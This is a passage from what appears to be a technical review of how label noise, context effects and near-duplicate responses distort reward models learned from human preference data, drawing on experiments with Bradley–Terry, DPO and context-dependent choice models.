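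Weights like these depend on which other variables the analyst controls for. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, controlling for which models wrote the answers, the type of question and several features at once. An answer that was one standard deviation longer won 1.2 percentage points less often, but this difference was not significant. One with more citations won 3.5 points less often, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found a slightly positive weight. Human choices were partly predictable from the text, but it is hard to tell which feature people were responding to.

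Repeating a comparison does not reveal this kind of bias. A labeller who always prefers the answer with more citations will have a perfect consistency score. A labeller who sees the same three responses again may also fall for the same decoy.

The same caution applies to AI judges, which look more reliable by these measures. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89.0% of comparisons when the order of the ideas changed, and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%. The two models gave the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for people. But models can agree because they share a bias. Hou and colleagues found that all four open-weight judges they tested favoured varied citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation, compared with 1.8 for people. One of the judges, Skywork-Critic, chose answers with more citations 12.8 points less often, or about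 0.5 in log-odds.

### Errors in the record

A developer can also record a choice wrongly. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the data set of GPT-4 ratings. Nobody noticed the bug until someone inspected the data by hand months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Such an error need not be random, because a bug changes scores according to a rule.

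Labellers may not notice such errors either. In four of each participant's 20 trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Participants detected only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

The swap took place after participants had made their choices, so the 91% figure does not show that 91% of labels are unreliable. Their justifications also suggest that many remembered something about their original choice. In 34.5% of swap trials, the reasons they gave fitted the response they had originally chosen, compared with 21% for the one on the screen. The page showed only one response, without its label, so participants could not check it against the other, whereas professional labelling tools often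 keep both in view.

Undetected swaps also aren't violations of IIA, since these participants always chose between two responses. The experiment shows that people can fail to notice a false record of their own choice, which is a reason to audit labelling software.

It is harder to say how many labels are wrong, because there is no independent answer key. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 133 votes from the public and judged 9.0% of them wrong and another 17.3% debatable. *RLTHF* (2025) approached the question indirectly, by training a reward model on all the original labels and then reversing every label the model disagreed with. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a data set of summaries. Models tuned on the altered labels improved more than those tuned on the originals. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reported a similar benefit from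 reversing the 20% of labels that its reward models supported least.

If every reversal counts equally, a net benefit implies that more than half of the reversed labels were wrong, which would be at least 12% of the labels in HH-RLHF. But a reward model cannot distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference, so some reversals may have replaced a minority's preferences with the majority's.

### Training on random flips

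Researchers measure the effect of label noise by reversing a known share of labels and retraining the model. Wu did this with the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and two networks, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels at random in five conditions, and 30% selectively in two others. Each condition was run with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, and all 56 resulting models were tested on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

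The flips had little effect on accuracy, meaning how often the model gave the labellers' preferred response the higher score. DeBERTa started at about 67% and lost 0.9 points with 10% flips, 2.5 with 20%, and 4.5 with 30%. Its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted a curve to the gap and estimated that it halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The contrast with accuracy is expected, since random flips compress score gaps but preserve the order of the scores. However, Gemma's figure is surprisingly high. In an ideal Bradley–Terry fit, flips at rate e multiply every gap by at most 1 − 2e, so the gap should halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower. Gemma's result may be partly due to training for a single pass over the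 data, or to the fitted curve, since Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%.

Real training also caused damage that the ideal fit does not predict. Compared with the model trained on clean labels, DeBERTa reversed its choice on 11% of test pairs with 10% flips and on 20% with 30% flips. The correlation between its scores and length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% flips. With 50% flips, the labels were pure noise but the rank correlation with length was 0.39, so the preference for length must have come from the network or the training process. Random errors can therefore produce a systematic bias in the scores if they obscure the information that would have corrected it.

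The accuracy results match earlier claims of robustness. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four data sets and concluded that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy.

This measure overstates how much the models retain, because random guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak is 65%, guessing retains 77% of it. The 78.9% result for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF could therefore mean that the model had lost most of what it had learned. The figures near 95% are more convincing. Shen and colleagues also found that noise moved the predicted probabilities towards 50%. This lowered the models' calibration error on UltraFeedback from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the models trained on the original labels were overconfident.

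Other studies' noise rates look more different than they are because the studies describe noise differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model trained on seven-level ratings, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model performed as well with 25% random labels as with clean ones, and still learned something useful with 50%. But a random label reverses a preference only if it falls on one of the three levels that point the wrong way. If most of the original ratings expressed a preference, replacing 25% of them with random labels reverses about 11%, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley–Terry reward model fell to chance when 50% of labels were flipped, but no method can learn a preference from labels that are right only half the time.

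*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports almost no drop in performance when "systematic" errors affect every label. These errors move a rating by one level, and the model compensates by adjusting the thresholds between levels. The errors do not depend on what a response contains, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of a bias towards length or citations.

### Errors with a pattern

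Wu's two selective conditions both reversed 30% of the labels, but one reversed the easiest pairs, with the largest score gaps, and the other the hardest, with the smallest. Reversing the easy pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing the hard ones nearly destroyed it in both networks. DeBERTa changed its choice on 23% of test pairs after the easy reversals and 40% after the hard ones, almost as many as with 50% random flips. A developer who knew only that 30% of the labels were wrong could not have predicted how much they would damage the reward model.

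The result is puzzling, though, because errors on easy pairs should do more harm than errors on close calls. If labellers choose A over B 52% of the time, reversing all their choices gives 48% and barely changes the implied reward gap. If they choose A 90% of the time, reversing their choices changes the gap from 2.2 to −2.2. The studies that improved their models by reversing labels with weak support also conflict with the result. Wu argues that ambiguous pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns, but the experiment does not test that explanation. The contrast is good evidence that the pattern of errors matters, but weaker evidence that errors on close calls do more harm.

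Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) make the same point in *Learning Where It Matters*, with a pattern that is easier to interpret. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on HH-RLHF using DPO and Dr. DPO, a variant designed to tolerate noisy labels. Some of the label flips were random, while others depended on length and made shorter responses look better. The table shows accuracy on test pairs, in percent.

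| Training method and type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

For ordinary DPO, reversing 10% of labels based on length did more damage than reversing 40% at random. Dr. DPO did better at lower rates of length-based reversal, but from 20% onwards it chose the wrong response more often than the right one. A method that assumes errors are random does not protect against systematic errors. DPO's accuracy rose when length-based reversals increased from 10% to 20%, so differences of two or three points may only reflect variation between training runs.

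*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also made the probability of a flip depend on features of the pair, including its length. All the standard methods lost accuracy sharply as the share of flips increased, and DPO was among the most sensitive. A method that learned a separate model of the flips did better, and its predicted flip probabilities were close to the true ones. However, the researchers had created the flips themselves, so they knew which kinds of features to include in that model.

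### Noise and context effects in the same unit

Log-odds make these influences comparable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the random element in a single choice has a standard deviation of 1.81.

| Influence on a choice | Size in log-odds | With more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random element in one choice | 1.81 (standard deviation) | Averages out |
| 20% random flips, true gap of 0.41 | −0.16 | Remains, but keeps the order |
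| 20% random flips, true gap of 2.20 | −1.15 | Remains, but keeps the order |
| Length, per scaled unit, in public arenas | +0.14 to +0.33 | Remains |
| Irrelevant citations in Search Arena, per scaled unit | +0.27 | Remains |
| Decoys in controlled experiments | −0.40 to +1.1 | Remains if it follows a feature |

A context effect of 0.20 is about a ninth the size of the random element in one choice. Nearly everything else that influences a label is also small next to this noise, including most real differences in quality between similar responses. With this much noise, one label provides almost no information about context effects, and a study with a few dozen choices will probably miss them.

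Label noise does not necessarily cause most of the error in a trained reward model. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs. At 63% agreement, each label carries about a quarter as much information as an error-free one, so the dataset is equivalent to about 42,000 error-free pairs. The standard error on the weight of one standardised feature is then about 0.01. A bias of 0.20 in that weight would be 20 times as large.

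The length-dependent flips can also be expressed in log-odds. If longer responses originally won half of their comparisons, reversing 10% of all labels in favour of shorter ones lowers that share to 40%, a shift of 0.41. A shift of this size was enough to bring DPO close to chance, and some decoy effects in the photograph experiments were at least as large. But Cho and colleagues made every flip favour shorter responses, whereas the decoys helped some targets and hurt others.

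The standard error of 0.01 is also too small if an effect varies between kinds of prompt. Hou and colleagues measured a length effect of about −0.05 in log-odds. With 12,249 comparisons, the simple formula would put that nearly three standard errors from zero, but it was not significant in their analysis, which let the effect differ between subjects, question types and pairs of models. If a context effect helps long answers on some topics and hurts them on others, the number of topics in the data may matter more than the number of labels.

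## Reward models trained on choices among several responses

In the noise experiments above, researchers had to alter labels to make a reward model score the wrong responses higher. When labellers choose among three or more responses, a model can make the same error even if every labeller picks the response they like and every choice is recorded accurately. Xu and colleagues derived this result, simulated it and reproduced it in a trained reward model. Their work is the strongest evidence that violating IIA can reverse a reward model's ranking of responses.

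### How a majority can lose

In the three-response example from the opening section, A1 and A2 are the two interchangeable responses, and B is the one that 40% of people like. The choice rates of 30%, 30% and 40% put B ahead of A1 by ln(4/3), or 0.29, although the correct gap is 0.41 in A1's favour.

The fit is wrong because A1's 30% share leaves out another 30% of people who like it just as much but picked its copy. A network that recognises the copies would not fix this. The reward model in the simulations has only two adjustable scores, one for each kind of response, so both copies get the same score. The fit is still wrong because the formula's denominator counts each copy as a separate option.

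### The condition for a reversal

In practice, a language model samples the responses, so the number of near-copies varies between choice sets. Suppose that a share p of labellers prefers one kind of response, and that each of the n responses in a set is of that kind with probability ζ, independently of the others. A set with only one kind reveals nothing about which kind people prefer. In the mixed sets, the majority's kind makes up on average the following share of the responses:

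F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

Xu and colleagues prove that for sets of three or more responses, if p is below F(ζ), the learned reward favours the minority's kind once there is enough data. To see why, suppose both kinds start with equal scores. The model then gives every response in a set the same probability, so it predicts that labellers will choose the majority's kind from mixed sets at the rate F(ζ). If the actual rate, p, is lower, training reduces that kind's score.

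The formula gives these thresholds, below which a majority loses:

| Responses per set | 60% of samples are the majority's kind | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 53% | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| 4 | 56% | 61% | 66% | 71% |
| 9 | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |

A mixed pair contains one response of each kind, so the threshold for pairs is 50% and any majority wins. Large majorities also win in small sets. For example, a mixed set of four contains at most three responses of the same kind, so any majority above 75% wins.

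In the simulations, 60% of people prefer the kind of response that the language model produces 80% of the time. That share is above the threshold for pairs (0.50), equal to the threshold for triples (0.60) and below the threshold for sets of four (0.66). Reward models trained on pairs therefore rank the two kinds correctly, while those trained on sets of four reverse the order, with a fitted gap of about 0.30 in favour of the kind the minority prefers. With triples, the two kinds would get equal scores given unlimited data, and sampling error would decide which scores higher in any finite data set.

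The reversal depends on the language model producing one kind of response more often than the other. If it produced both equally often, the threshold would be 50% for every set size, and the fitted gap for triples would be 0.46 in the majority's favour, close to the correct 0.41. Xu and colleagues point out that the reversal is a risk when the language model already tends to produce what most people want, because it then fills the choice sets with near-copies of the popular kind.

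Their result for the tuned language model is more extreme than a developer should expect, because in their analysis the weight on the reward grows with the number of labels while the penalty for moving away from the starting point stays fixed. Even a small gap in scores is then enough to make the language model produce only the minority's kind of response. They prove that DPO has the same outcome.

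When the penalty strength β is fixed, the damage depends on its value. Suppose again that 80% of the language model's responses are initially of the majority's kind. With β at 0.5, tuning on the correct scores raises this to 90%, while tuning on the scores from sets of four lowers it to 69%. With β at 0.1, the correct scores raise it to 99.6% and the scores from sets of four lower it to 17%. Best-of-N selection with the reversed scores picks a minority response whenever the samples include one, which happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with 16.

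### The reversal in a trained reward model

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a real reward model makes the same mistake. They built it on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. The two training sets had 800 queries each. Each query in the first set had one answer from each GPT model, while each query in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

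GPT-4 also simulated the labellers. In 70% of cases, its instructions were to choose as someone who wanted to learn more about the question, and in the other 30% as someone who wanted a concise answer. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it saw two answers or four.

The test set had 1,000 pairs of new answers, one from each model. The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated labellers about 70% of the time and almost always gave the GPT-4 answer the higher score. The one trained on sets of four agreed with them less than 50% of the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. These results are averages over three training runs.

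In the sets of four, each GPT-4 answer received about 23% of the choices and the GPT-3.5 answer about 30%, which implies a gap of 0.25 in favour of GPT-3.5. The pairwise choices imply a gap of 0.85 in favour of GPT-4. The theory predicts a difference in this direction.

The paper's explanation of the result contains a mistake. It describes a labeller who picks the concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5, and claims that under IIA this probability would rise to 2/3 if there were three informative answers. IIA would keep the odds between the concise answer and each informative answer at 2 to 3, so the probability of picking the concise answer would fall to 2/(2 + 3 + 3 + 3), or 2/11. The 2/3 figure comes from a later step, where the labeller still picks the concise answer 2/5 of the time from the larger set and each informative answer 1/5 of the time. The odds in the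 fitted model are then 2 to 1, so it predicts that the concise answer would win 2/3 of direct comparisons. The corrected explanation supports the paper's conclusion equally well.

### How far the result carries over to people

In the experiment, a real network trained on such choices learned the wrong order. The researchers wrote the mixed tastes into GPT-4's instructions, so the result is not evidence that human labellers make such choices. They also used only one prompt, although they mention that others led to similar results.

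Every query had a three-to-one imbalance, which is close to a worst case. At that ratio, any majority below 75% loses. If developers sampled four answers independently, a 70% majority would lose only if about 88% or more of the samples were of the kind it preferred. The kind with more answers might also be the popular one for some prompts and the unpopular one for others, which would partly cancel the error.

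The near-copies must also be close substitutes. The similarity effect must exceed 0.41 in log-odds to reverse a 60–40 preference, and 0.85 to reverse a 70–30 preference. The shift of 0.53 in the inference task described earlier would reverse only the 60–40 preference, and the shift of 0.15 with rectangles would reverse neither. The experiment also provides no evidence about decoy or compromise effects, since no answer had to change how labellers judged another.

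Some evidence that people do choose this way comes from robotics. Robots often infer what people want using a model in which people choose paths according to the multinomial logit. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this model on 77 online participants, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid.

One group could go left or right by mirror-image paths of equal length, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original. IIA predicts that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. A logit fitted to the larger set would give the left path a utility about 0.7 higher than each path on the right, although the first group slightly preferred the right.

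The study is small, with 37 people in the group that saw the added paths. Bobu and colleagues report a significant difference from the predicted 23%, but their test treats the other group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors. The result is in the expected direction, but it needs testing in a larger study, preferably one that uses texts.

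### Splitting choices and rankings into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice among several responses into pairwise choices, which might give more robust results. They do not test this or work out an example. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the error remains after the conversion.

The most obvious method pairs the chosen response with every rejected one. In the example with A1, A2 and B, a majority labeller who picks A1 produces two pairs, A1 over B and A1 over its copy A2. A minority labeller also produces two, B over A1 and B over A2. B wins an average of 0.8 comparisons per labeller against A1 and A2 and loses 0.6. The odds are again 4 to 3, so the fitted gap is still 0.29 in the minority's favour.

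*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) also describes pairing the chosen response with one randomly selected rejected response. This halves the number of pairs in the example, but the odds are 0.4 to 0.3, so the result is no better.

Both methods fail for the same reason. The data include a comparison between A1 and B only when one of them was chosen from the whole set, so the odds of A1 over B in the pairs equal the ratio of their shares in the set. That ratio would be correct if IIA held.

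Full rankings solve the problem in this example because they include every labeller's comparison of A1 with B, even when the labeller puts A2 first. The majority ranks both A1 and A2 above B, and the minority ranks B above both. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs gives A1 and A2 a combined average of 1.2 wins over B per labeller, against 0.8 for B, so the fitted gap is the correct 0.41.

The table extends the calculation to four responses, three of them interchangeable, still with a 60–40 split. A positive gap favours the kind of response the majority prefers, and the correct gap is +0.41 throughout. "Direct fit" means the multinomial logit for single choices and the Plackett–Luce model for rankings.

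| What labellers report | Direct fit | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Full ranking of three | +0.69 | +0.41 |
| Best of four | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Best two of four, in order | +0.16 | 0 |
| Full ranking of four | +0.88 | +0.41 |

Fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly to full rankings restores the order but exaggerates the gap. When a labeller ranks A1 first and A2 second, the same taste explains both placements, but the model treats them as independent choices and so counts that taste twice.

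Some statistical guarantees exist for splitting rankings, but they do not apply here because they assume that labellers follow the Plackett–Luce model, and therefore IIA. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves which ways of splitting recover the correct scores under this model, including pairing each ranked response with everything below it. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) warns that splitting partial rankings can give wrong scores, but finds that splitting full rankings performs about as well as a direct fit. When labellers don't follow the model, splitting and direct fitting can give different results, as the table shows.

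*Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) cites a proof that, for random utility models in general, no way of splitting rankings into pairs recovers the correct scores. In such models, full rankings may still give the correct rate at which one response in each pair is preferred to the other, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those rates may not recover the right utilities.

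Full rankings also take more work, and they correct only for vote splitting. If a decoy makes A1 look better to a labeller, the labeller will rank A1 higher, and every pair derived from the ranking will contain the error.

### Training on larger sets without mixed tastes

Training on choices among several responses sometimes succeeds. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on choices from sets of five responses, using a version of DPO based on the multinomial logit. The table shows, for each of three sets of prompts, the percentage of the tuned model's answers that GPT-4.1-mini preferred to reference answers.

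| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on pairs | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| Multinomial logit, best of five | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Multinomial logit, best two in order | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the best two | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |

The methods that used larger sets directly did better than ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, this advantage nearly disappeared when the evaluation adjusted for length. Choosing the best of five scored 41.3%, and DPO scored 41.2%.

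These results do not contradict Xu and colleagues, because all the choices came from a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. It scores each response separately, so the other responses in a set cannot affect a response's score. The choices also reflect one set of preferences rather than those of people who disagree, so near-copies cannot split the vote.

As noted earlier, even a single labeller's choices can produce the reversal if the labeller distinguishes near-copies that the trained model cannot, and the preferred kind varies between prompts that the model does not distinguish. Tang and Feng did not test for this directly, but in their results such errors were evidently not severe enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra responses.

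The poor result from splitting is harder to explain, since in theory those pairs should give the same scores as a direct fit. One possible reason is that Skywork always ranks the same responses the same way. The true choice rates are then 0% and 100%, which no finite gap in scores can match, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Splitting rankings may make the reward model worse even when labellers agree.

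### Near-copies in pairwise data

Showing two responses at a time prevents near-copies from splitting a vote, but they can still distort the reward by changing which comparisons the data contain. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, demonstrate this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and also played three types of labeller:

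| Share of labellers | Likes most | In between | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons between randomly chosen topics and trained small reward networks on them. Romance had the highest average score. They then added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which is nearly the same as food, and collected another 1,000 comparisons. This time art had the highest score, although the labellers' tastes had not changed.

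The Borda count explains the switch. If the simulated labellers followed their instructions exactly, romance would beat art 70% of the time, art would beat food 70% of the time, and food would beat romance 60% of the time. With three topics, the average win rates against the others are 55% for romance, 50% for art and 45% for food. Adding restaurants gives each topic another opponent that performs like food. Romance usually loses to food, so its average falls to 50%. Art usually beats food, so its average rises to 57%.

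This failure requires more unusual preferences than the one with larger sets, since the majority preferences here form a cycle. As explained earlier, the Borda count cannot reverse a majority preference when strong stochastic transitivity holds, however many near-copies the data contain. But in the example from Xu and colleagues, the choices between pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the order still reverses once labellers see three responses together. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that their case study does not show how often near-copies cause problems in practice, and that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not divide so sharply by topic.

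Some training methods are vulnerable to near-copies even with ideal pairwise data. Xu and colleagues analyse inclusive learning, which does not train a separate reward model but uses the language model's own log-probability of a response as its reward. If people choose a response of one kind over a response of another 60% of the time, the method makes the language model 1.5 times as likely to produce that particular response. But if there are 10 ways to write the popular kind and 100 ways to write the other, the unpopular kind is more likely overall:

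P(popular kind) = (1.5 × 10) / (1.5 × 10 + 100) ≈ 13%

They prove a similar result for another method, sequence likelihood calibration. Since there are usually more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one, they expect both methods to favour longer answers. When trained on pairs, DPO avoids this problem because its reward depends on how much the probability of a response has changed from the starting model. The number of phrasings affects the probability under both the starting model and the trained one, so it cancels out.

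### Counting near-copies once

If a developer can identify the near-copies, a simple correction is available. Bobu and colleagues adapted an earlier choice rule by Gul and colleagues into a model called LESS, which divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options in the set:

P(A from S) is proportional to exp(r(A)) / (the sum of s(A, X) over every option X in S)

The similarity s falls as two options become less alike. Suppose s is 1 between A1 and A2, as it is between any option and itself, and 0 between either of them and B. The model then divides the weights of A1 and A2 by 2 and B's by 1. Fitting it to the choice rates of 30%, 30% and 40% gives exp(r(A1) − r(B)) = 2 × 0.3/0.4 = 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, which is correct.

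For pairwise data, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, so that near-copies divide one response's weight between them. In an example with three responses at corners of a square, one response has a weight of 0.375, and after a near-copy of it is added, the two have a combined weight of 0.42. The researchers prove that this method is robust to near-copies, and in the Paris experiment the average scores hardly changed when they added restaurants. Dong and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Hollender and Kraiczy that changes the weights in the Bradley–Terry loss and analyses its robustness to near-copies.

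There is less evidence that such corrections improve rewards learned from real people. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, where the true rewards were known, LESS inferred the rewards more accurately when the simulated people followed LESS, and the standard model did better when they followed the logit. The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. These people's true rewards were unknown, so the researchers measured how much the inferred reward varied when they compared a demonstration with different random samples of alternative paths.

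In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the standard model from one person's demonstration with samples of 10 to 100 alternatives, but not with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent. They suggest that demonstrations unlike most of the alternatives dominate the standard model's fit, which makes it stable whether or not it is correct.

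Both corrections also need a measure of similarity that matches how labellers see the responses. An embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers, may place two solutions to a maths problem very close together if they differ in only one digit. But if that digit makes one solution wrong, labellers will not treat the two as interchangeable. They may all choose the correct solution, and dividing its weight by 2 would then make its fitted score too high.

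## Choice models that allow context effects, tested on human data

The corrections in the previous section handle only near-copies. More general choice models let any option change how people judge the others, and researchers have fitted several of them to recorded human choices. If context effects distort what Bradley–Terry learns, these models should predict new choices better. For reward learning, they should also rank the options more accurately, which better prediction does not guarantee.

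### Three ways to let the choice set matter

The linear context logit keeps the multinomial logit but lets the weight of each attribute depend on the average option in the choice set. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, define an option's score as

score = (θ + M x̄) · x

Here x lists the option's attributes, x̄ is the average of x over the choice set, and θ holds the base weights. Each entry of the matrix M determines how much the average level of one attribute changes the weight of another. With d attributes, the model has d + d² parameters.

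Their example describes restaurants by price, speed of service and wine selection, with base weights of −1, 1 and 1. When the average price in the set is high, M lowers the weight on speed to 0 and raises the weight on wine to 2. A steakhouse scores 2 points more than a slower restaurant with better wine at the base weights, but 2 points less at the adjusted weights.

Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to existing data and found, for instance, that people picked more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had high star ratings. They describe such findings as correlations. People who want luxury may search for highly rated hotels and also be willing to pay more. If so, the choice set reflects their taste rather than changing it.

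Bower and Balzano proposed in 2020 that people compare options only on the attributes that vary most within the choice set. Their model, as described by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, calculates the variance of each attribute across the set, keeps the k most variable and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to those. This would explain the earlier example of the trips to Paris and Rome, because the model would ignore the extra dollar in the comparison with Rome. The rule can also produce the kind of cycle described earlier, because a different attribute can decide each pair.

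De Peuter and colleagues build on a cognitive theory that Howes and colleagues published in 2016. In this theory, people have stable preferences but see the options imperfectly. A choice takes three steps:

1. The chooser forms a rough estimate of each option's utility, equal to the true utility plus random noise.
2. The chooser compares every two options on each attribute and notes only which is higher or whether they are about equal, sometimes wrongly.
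3. The chooser combines both kinds of evidence into an expected utility for each option and picks the highest.

A decoy effect follows from the second step. Suppose options have two independent attributes of equal weight, each following a standard normal distribution, and the chooser has no direct estimate of utility. If A is better on one attribute and B on the other, their expected utilities are equal. Now add a decoy that is worse than B on both attributes but better than A on A's weak one. A then ranks first on one attribute and last on the other, while B ranks second and first. The highest of three random draws from a standard normal averages 0.85, the middle one 0 and the lowest −0.85. The decoy therefore gives the chooser evidence in B's favour, raising B's expected utility to 0.85 while A's stays at 0.

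These comparisons add less when the chooser's direct estimate is better. So if the theory is right, decoys should matter least when labellers can accurately judge the responses' overall quality.

Exact choice probabilities under this theory take too long to calculate, so De Peuter and colleagues trained one neural network to approximate the chooser's expected utilities and a second, which they call a surrogate, to approximate the resulting choices. For sets of three gambles, the surrogate's underlying utility estimates gave the same ranking as the original calculation 92% of the time. They also built a combined model that adds the shifting weights of the linear context logit to the surrogate.

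### Predicting held-out choices

De Peuter and colleagues compared the models on four data sets. In Hotels, each participant chose one of three hotels described by price and review rating. In District-Smart, people chose the more compact of two electoral districts. The models used six geometric measures of each district. Car-Alt contains choices among six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars with 21 attributes. In Dumbalska, participants ranked three properties by value for money, and the models predicted the top choice separately for each participant.

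The table gives the total loss (minus log-probability) on held-out choices. The last two columns are averages per choice.

| Data set | Bradley–Terry | Best context model | Reduction | Gain over Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 536 (surrogate and combined) | 6.5% | 0.062 | 0.155 |
| District-Smart | 3,432 | 3,276 (combined) | 4.5% | 0.028 | 0.055 |
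| Car-Alt | 7,414 | 7,290 (linear context logit) | 1.7% | 0.030 | 0.199 |
| Dumbalska | 103,669 | 99,147 (combined) | 4.4% | 0.024 | 0.470 |

The gains are statistically reliable but modest. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice rose from 39% to 41% on Hotels, from 53% to 54% on District-Smart, from 20% to 21% on Car-Alt and from 53% to 55% on Dumbalska. Bower and Balzano's model did no better overall than Bradley–Terry on any of the four datasets. It could differ little from Bradley–Terry on Hotels and Dumbalska, because with two attributes it must either use both, which makes it Bradley–Terry, or ignore one.

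Researchers designed two of these data sets, Hotels and Dumbalska, to provoke context effects. The six choice sets in Hotels target the decoy, compromise and similarity effects, and those in Dumbalska cover the full range of possible decoy positions. A developer who samples responses from a language model does not arrange them this way, so the gains on these data sets probably overstate the gains on ordinary labelling data. The Hotels result also does not show that the model can predict choices among new hotels, because about 600 people chose from the same six sets, and the held-out choices come from the sets used in training.

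Although the choice sets in Dumbalska were designed to produce context effects, modeling those effects added only about 5% to Bradley–Terry's improvement over guessing. Choices depended mostly on the two attributes, which were the rent and the participant's own valuation of the property. This supports the view that context effects are small compared with real differences in value, at least in how much they help prediction.

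The surrogate is also hard to fit. De Peuter and colleagues started the fit from up to 50 random points and kept the best result. When they ran 20 separate fits on one split of the data, the surrogate's average loss per choice was 1.620 on Car-Alt, where Bradley–Terry's was 1.575, and 0.568 on Dumbalska, where Bradley–Terry's was 0.567. They attribute the poor result on Car-Alt to having too few choice sets to train the networks.

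### What a gain on pairs can mean

District-Smart contains only pairs, so its gain cannot come from a third option, but the gain is still large. Near an even split, a model that misses a shift of 0.20 in log-odds loses about 0.005 per choice. To lose 0.028, it would have to miss a shift of about 0.47 in every comparison.

Part of the explanation is that De Peuter and colleagues gave every model a linear utility function, so each extra unit of a measure always adds the same amount to a district's Bradley–Terry score. The linear context logit escapes this restriction even when there is no context effect. With one attribute, and values a and b for the two options, its log-odds are

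(θ + m(a + b)/2)(a − b) = (θa + ma²/2) − (θb + mb²/2)

The right-hand side is a difference between two fixed scores. On pairs, the model is therefore a Bradley–Terry model with a curved score.

For example, suppose a context model multiplies each answer's length L, in hundreds of words, by a weight that starts at 0.30 and falls by 0.05 for each hundred words in the average length of the answers being compared. For answers of 400 and 200 words, the weight is 0.15 and the longer answer leads by 0.30. A fixed score of 0.30L − 0.025L² produces the same lead, with scores of 0.80 and 0.50. The two models differ only when a third answer is added. If that answer has 900 words, the lead falls to 0.10 under the context model but stays at 0.30 under the fixed score.

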